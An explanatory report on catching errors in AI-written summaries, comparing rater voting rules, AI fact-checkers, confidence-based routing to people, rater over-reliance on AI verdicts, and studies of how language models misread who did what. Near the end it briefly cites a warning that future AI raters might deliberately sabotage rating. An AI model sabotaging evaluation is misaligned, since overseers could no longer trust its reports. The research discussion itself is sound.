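Suppose three raters work independently and each catches 21% of the errors, the recall of individual annotators in the medical study by Cecil and Freedman. A majority vote counts an error only if at least two of the three mark it, so its recall is:

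3 × 0.21² × 0.79 + 0.21³ = 0.114

That is about 11%, roughly half of what one rater finds alone. If a mark from any of the three is enough, recall is:

1 − 0.79³ = 0.507

Accepting any mark from three raters catches about 51% of the errors. If each rater has recall *p*, a majority of three has recall 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is higher than *p* only when *p* is above one-half. Adding raters widens the gap between accepting any mark and requiring a majority. With nine raters, a majority vote catches 2.4% of the errors, while accepting any mark catches 88%.

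The medical study shows that requiring raters to agree can hide many errors. Its first-round annotators unanimously found an error in only six sections. Medical experts later reviewed 834 disputed or otherwise suspect sections and confirmed an error in 692 of them.

If a sentence counts as wrong whenever any rater flags it, every rater's false alarms count too. The next table assumes 1,000 sentences, 100 of them wrong, and raters who each wrongly flag 2% of the 900 correct ones.

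| Rule | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 21 | 18 | 54% |
| At least two of three raters | 11 | 1 | 91% |
| Any of three raters | 51 | 53 | 49% |

Under the "any" rule, about half the flags are wrong, so someone has to adjudicate them. The adjudicator reads only 104 sentences instead of 1,000, and a perfect one would confirm the 51 real errors and reject the false alarms. Real adjudicators are less reliable. When two of Cecil and Freedman's medical experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time.

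### When raters miss the same errors

The 51% figure is based on the assumption that each rater's misses are unrelated to the others', which is false if raters share a blind spot. For example, each rater might catch 40% of the easier half of the errors and 2% of the harder half, which still averages 21%.

| Rule | Easier half | Harder half | Overall | Overall if all errors were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
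| One rater | 40% | 2% | 21% | 21% |
| At least two of three | 35% | 0.1% | 18% | 11% |
| Any of three | 78% | 6% | 42% | 51% |
| Any of nine | 99% | 17% | 58% | 88% |

Nine raters together find nearly all of the easier half of errors but miss five-sixths of the harder half. A majority vote discards almost every hard error that anyone catches, because a second rater rarely catches the same one. If role reversals were in the harder half, voting would remove nearly all of them from the labels.

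Raters often mark different passages. In *Real-World Summarization*, two rounds of human annotation produced 176 and 154 error marks. Their overlap, measured by F1 score (which combines precision and recall), was only 0.34 out of 1, even when error types did not have to match. GPT-4o made 258 marks, which overlapped less with the first round, at 0.19.

Low overlap could mean that raters are finding different errors, in which case pooling their marks could help, or that they are raising different false alarms. About half the marks that experts checked in this study were false alarms, which probably explain much of the difference between raters.

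### Sending the AI's doubtful cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested ways of combining raters with an AI checker. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users and asked whether each was accurate. Specially trained fact-checkers supplied the reference labels. The 475 raters came from the crowdwork site Prolific and could look things up online.

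The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rater | 75.1% |
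| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with people judging its low-confidence cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Majority voting helped because each rater was right well over half the time across all sentences, including the correct ones. Five independent raters who are each right 75.1% of the time would reach 90% accuracy by majority vote. These raters, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, reached only 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%). Either figure implies that many of them were wrong about the same sentences.

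People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate where its confidence was 62% or lower. That was true of 280 sentences, on which the AI scored 60.5% and the human majority 71.3%. Handing those sentences to people improves overall accuracy by the share of sentences handed over multiplied by the difference in accuracy:

280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

This accounts for the rise from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they scored, so the gain might be smaller on new material. However, a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

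Routing by confidence can't correct errors the AI makes with high confidence. The reported accuracies imply that the AI judged about 236 sentences wrongly, and that about 125 of these were among the 1,638 that no person saw. If an AI checker tends to miss role reversals, it may pass them with high confidence, so raters would never see them. Also sending raters a random sample of the confident verdicts would at least reveal the problem.

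### Why seeing the AI's verdict misled raters

Jain and colleagues also tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Different groups saw different parts of the AI's output, and one group had no help. Only search results with selected quotes significantly improved average accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right shows why.

| What raters saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
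|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Seeing the verdict helped raters most when it was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, so the net benefit was small. Raters relied on the verdict too much, giving up correct judgments they would have reached alone.

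Raters can accept a verdict without weighing the evidence, but they still have to decide what a quote means. A quote can also be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Raters relied too much on the AI despite on-screen warnings in several places that the information could mislead them. Financial incentives did not prevent this either. Raters who could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy were still significantly less accurate when they saw a wrong verdict with its reasoning.

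Showing raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts avoided over-reliance on the AI but did not make them more accurate. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than raters with no help, though the difference was not significant. They had at least twice as much text to read as any other group, and the researchers suspect that many ignored it.

When raters check a summary of a document, an AI could give them evidence without a verdict by showing the matching line of the source. A rater checking "the chair warned the auditor" would see "the auditor warned the bank's chair about the loans", but no label of "supported" or "unsupported". This would also spare the rater a long search. The approach depends on the AI finding the right line, and Jain and colleagues did not test it on role reversals or on checking against a single source.

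### Why the benefit faded

The same pool of raters later repeated the work with more practice. Without help, individual accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on all the sentences and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 difficult ones. Quotes no longer improved accuracy significantly, and seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

Quotes may have stopped helping because practised raters had learned to find good evidence themselves. The growing harm from verdicts is simpler to explain, because raters who copy the AI give up better judgments as they improve. Suppose raters copy the AI on half of the difficult sentences, where it is right 60.5% of the time, and judge the rest themselves. Raters who would otherwise score 67.3% lose 3.4 points, and those who would otherwise score 74.1% lose 6.8.

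The 91.3% result may also partly reflect practice, because the researchers collected those ratings after opening the task to people from all the earlier experiments. These raters may have been more experienced than those behind the 89.3%. In the later round, the combination of AI and people reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotes. Handing over the difficult sentences helped in both rounds, but evidence added a further gain only in the first.

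### Do language models misread as people do?

An AI checker helps human raters most when it catches errors they miss. Early chatbots were poor at this. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of ChatGPT questions like "Snoopy is a black and white cat in what famous Charles Schulz comic strip?" (Snoopy is a dog) and told it to report such errors. It reported 13% of closely related wrong words, such as "cat", and 17% of more distant ones, such as "mouse". People also miss more of the closely related errors, but the chatbot's difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded examples printed in earlier papers.

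ChatGPT also repaired implausible sentences. After reading "The mother gave the candle the daughter", it usually answered that the daughter had received something. For sentences like this, 74% of its interpretations were non-literal.

Other early models made different mistakes from people. In *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023) tested four models, the newest of which was GPT-3, on sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine but has no clear meaning. None of the models consistently matched people's judgments or reliably treated the sentences as faulty.

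Researchers have also looked inside models for information about who did what. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared how four models represented sentences such as these:

- "The lawyer saved the author."
- "The author was saved by the lawyer."
- "The author saved the lawyer."

The first two sentences mean the same thing, and people rated such pairs as more similar than pairs with the roles reversed. In all four models, however, the internal representation of the first sentence was closer to that of the third, which has the same grammar but the opposite meaning. The researchers also examined the components that relate words to one another in one model, BERT, and some of these did track roles accurately. Role information was therefore available, but it had little influence on the representation of the whole sentence.

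In *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) measured the probability that language models gave the verb in phrases such as "which waitress the customer served". Swapping the waitress and the customer changed the models' predictions less than replacing one of the nouns with an unsuitable one. People's early brain responses show the same pattern. "The hearty meal was devouring" does not produce that early response in people, but it affected the models much more than either change.

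These studies used small or old models trained only to predict words, so they are weak evidence about current AI judges. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tested newer chatbots and reasoning models. They mixed sums into sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", had the models solve the sums, and then asked who had blended whom. With the extra task, GPT-4o more often chose the likelier event, such as the bartender blending the cocktail. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini also became slightly less accurate on such sentences, but their accuracy stayed close to 100%.

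People showed a similar effect. Among the 14 participants with usable data, the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences grew from 2.5 to 6.4 percentage points when they had to add numbers between the words, though the group was too small for a statistical test. Raters don't do arithmetic while reading summaries, but the result suggests a reason not to ask one AI checker to judge accuracy, tone and formatting at once.

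How closely models resemble people also depends on the type of sentence. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested seven difficult structures. The gap in average accuracy between people and models was 0.17 on garden-path sentences, which readers at first misread, and 0.35 on the others. *When Context Misleads* (2026) used Dutch texts from three experiments on people and found signs that ten models share another human lapse, mistaking a short incoherent passage for a coherent one.

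Models can also make errors that people do not. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested both on sentences with the invented verb "blorked". The models were less accurate on passive sentences than on active ones, while people's accuracy did not reliably differ between the two.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a semantic illusion, the counterpart of the Moses illusion, as a wrong answer from a model that can answer the same or an equivalent question correctly. It notes that few researchers have explored the idea in language models.

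### How AI judges handle swapped facts

Recent AI judges do very well when a swap is the only difference between two answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had one AI model plant errors in another model's answers to difficult questions, many of them about code and mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each faulty answer with the original.

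| Planted error | Judge preferred the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Cause and effect exchanged | 96.6% |
| Essential detail left out | 98.7% |
| Name, number or term replaced with a related one | 99.4% |
| Logical relation reversed | 99.2% |

The replaced names and terms are plausible substitutions, such as one software library's name for another's. Exchanging cause and effect is the error closest to a role reversal, and the judge did slightly worse on it than on the other errors. But the rest of the wording barely changed, which makes this an easy test for both people and AI judges.

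The judge did much worse when the answers also differed in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each faulty answer twice, once with feedback explaining the error and once without. In 205 cases, only the rewrite with feedback fixed the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the corrected answer in 54.6% of these, and otherwise chose the faulty one or called a tie. It tended to favour improvements in style over corrections of content.

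Part of the difficulty is that the AI judge and the AI writer have similar weaknesses. One Gemini model had failed to fix these errors unaided, and another often failed to detect that they remained. When a much weaker model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the rewrites, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the corrected answer 80.9% of the time. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the Qwen rewrites, it was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix without feedback, but 72.2% of the time on those it could fix only with feedback.

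An AI model also decided which rewrites had fixed the error. It agreed well with a human check on the planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on errors from real conversations (0.24), so the judge's lower scores on real conversations, 34% and 54%, are less reliable.

AI judges can also favour what they learned in training over the text they are given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges a question, an answer to grade and a reference answer. They then replaced the reference with a wrong name or term and told the judges to grade against it. On science questions with a random replacement, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than three percentage points on every set of questions.

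The judges performed worse mostly because they rejected answers that matched the altered reference. This is the opposite of the Moses illusion, but when a source contains a surprising claim, a judge that relies on its own knowledge could reject a faithful summary, just as a human rater could because of their expectations. Larger judges were not consistently more robust, and neither worked examples nor detailed instructions solved the problem. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the version that does not.

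Swaps are harder to find in a large document. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) had a model check a table of facts from research papers. The researchers had swapped two columns and two rows, which attached 40 entries to the wrong heading or paper. The model marked all 40 correct and cited page numbers. It also missed nine of ten wrong publication dates, so this looks more like poor checking in general than a particular weakness with swaps. By contrast, the newer checker in *Evaluation-as-Search* caught nearly all the answers that named the wrong speaker.

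No AI judge in these tests had to compare a source with a paraphrase that swapped two people's roles in an event. The closest results suggest that the best current judges would catch most such errors in short, closely matched texts, but don't show how many they would catch in longer ones.

### Should AI judges replace raters?

Judged by average performance, there is a strong case for replacing raters with AI checkers. Jain and colleagues' AI checker beat a majority of raters by several points, using a model that is now well out of date. In the medical study, GPT-5 found more than three times as many errors as a typical annotator. An AI judge can also check every clause of every summary, which would be expensive with human raters.

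The best argument against adding an AI checker is that it may miss the same errors that an AI writer makes. If developers train a language model on the checker's scores, the training won't penalize those errors, just as it doesn't penalize role reversals that most raters overlook. Using a checker from another developer might reduce this overlap, but that checker can also be less accurate than the writer.

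Developers would also still need people to assess how good the judge is. Jain and colleagues add that future AI raters might deliberately sabotage the rating process, and that people are right by definition about what people want. These are reasons to keep people involved, but not to have them reread every sentence, because neither implies that human raters are especially good at noticing who warned whom.

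Raters still find errors that AI misses. In Cecil and Freedman's study, medical experts confirmed errors in about 173 sections that GPT-5 had passed. At most 35 of those contained planted errors that everyone had overlooked, so human annotators had flagged roughly 140.

### When a combination beats either alone

If a flag from either a person or an AI triggers a review, the combination misses only the errors that both miss. An AI checker with 67% recall and a rater with 21% have a combined recall of 67% if the AI finds everything the rater finds, 88% if they find entirely different errors, and 74% (1 − 0.33 × 0.79) if their misses are independent.

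Handing a case over to a person replaces the AI's verdict with the person's. This improves accuracy whenever people do better than the AI on the cases they receive, even if they do worse overall.

Overall scores can't show which checker would add most to a group of raters. Suppose a batch contains 50 role reversals and 50 wrong numbers. Raters find 10% of the reversals and 70% of the wrong numbers. Checker A finds 10% of the reversals and 90% of the wrong numbers, while checker B finds 80% and 20%. The table assumes that misses are independent within each kind of error.

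| Who checks | Role reversals found | Wrong numbers found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Checker A | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Checker B | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Raters and checker A | 9.5 | 48.5 | 58 |
| Raters and checker B | 41 | 38 | 79 |

Checkers A and B find the same number of errors on their own, but B finds more than twice as many errors that the raters missed. A developer who used the raters' labels as the answer key would probably choose A, because it finds 32 of the 40 errors in those labels and B finds 11. The 36 reversals that B catches and the raters missed would count as false alarms.
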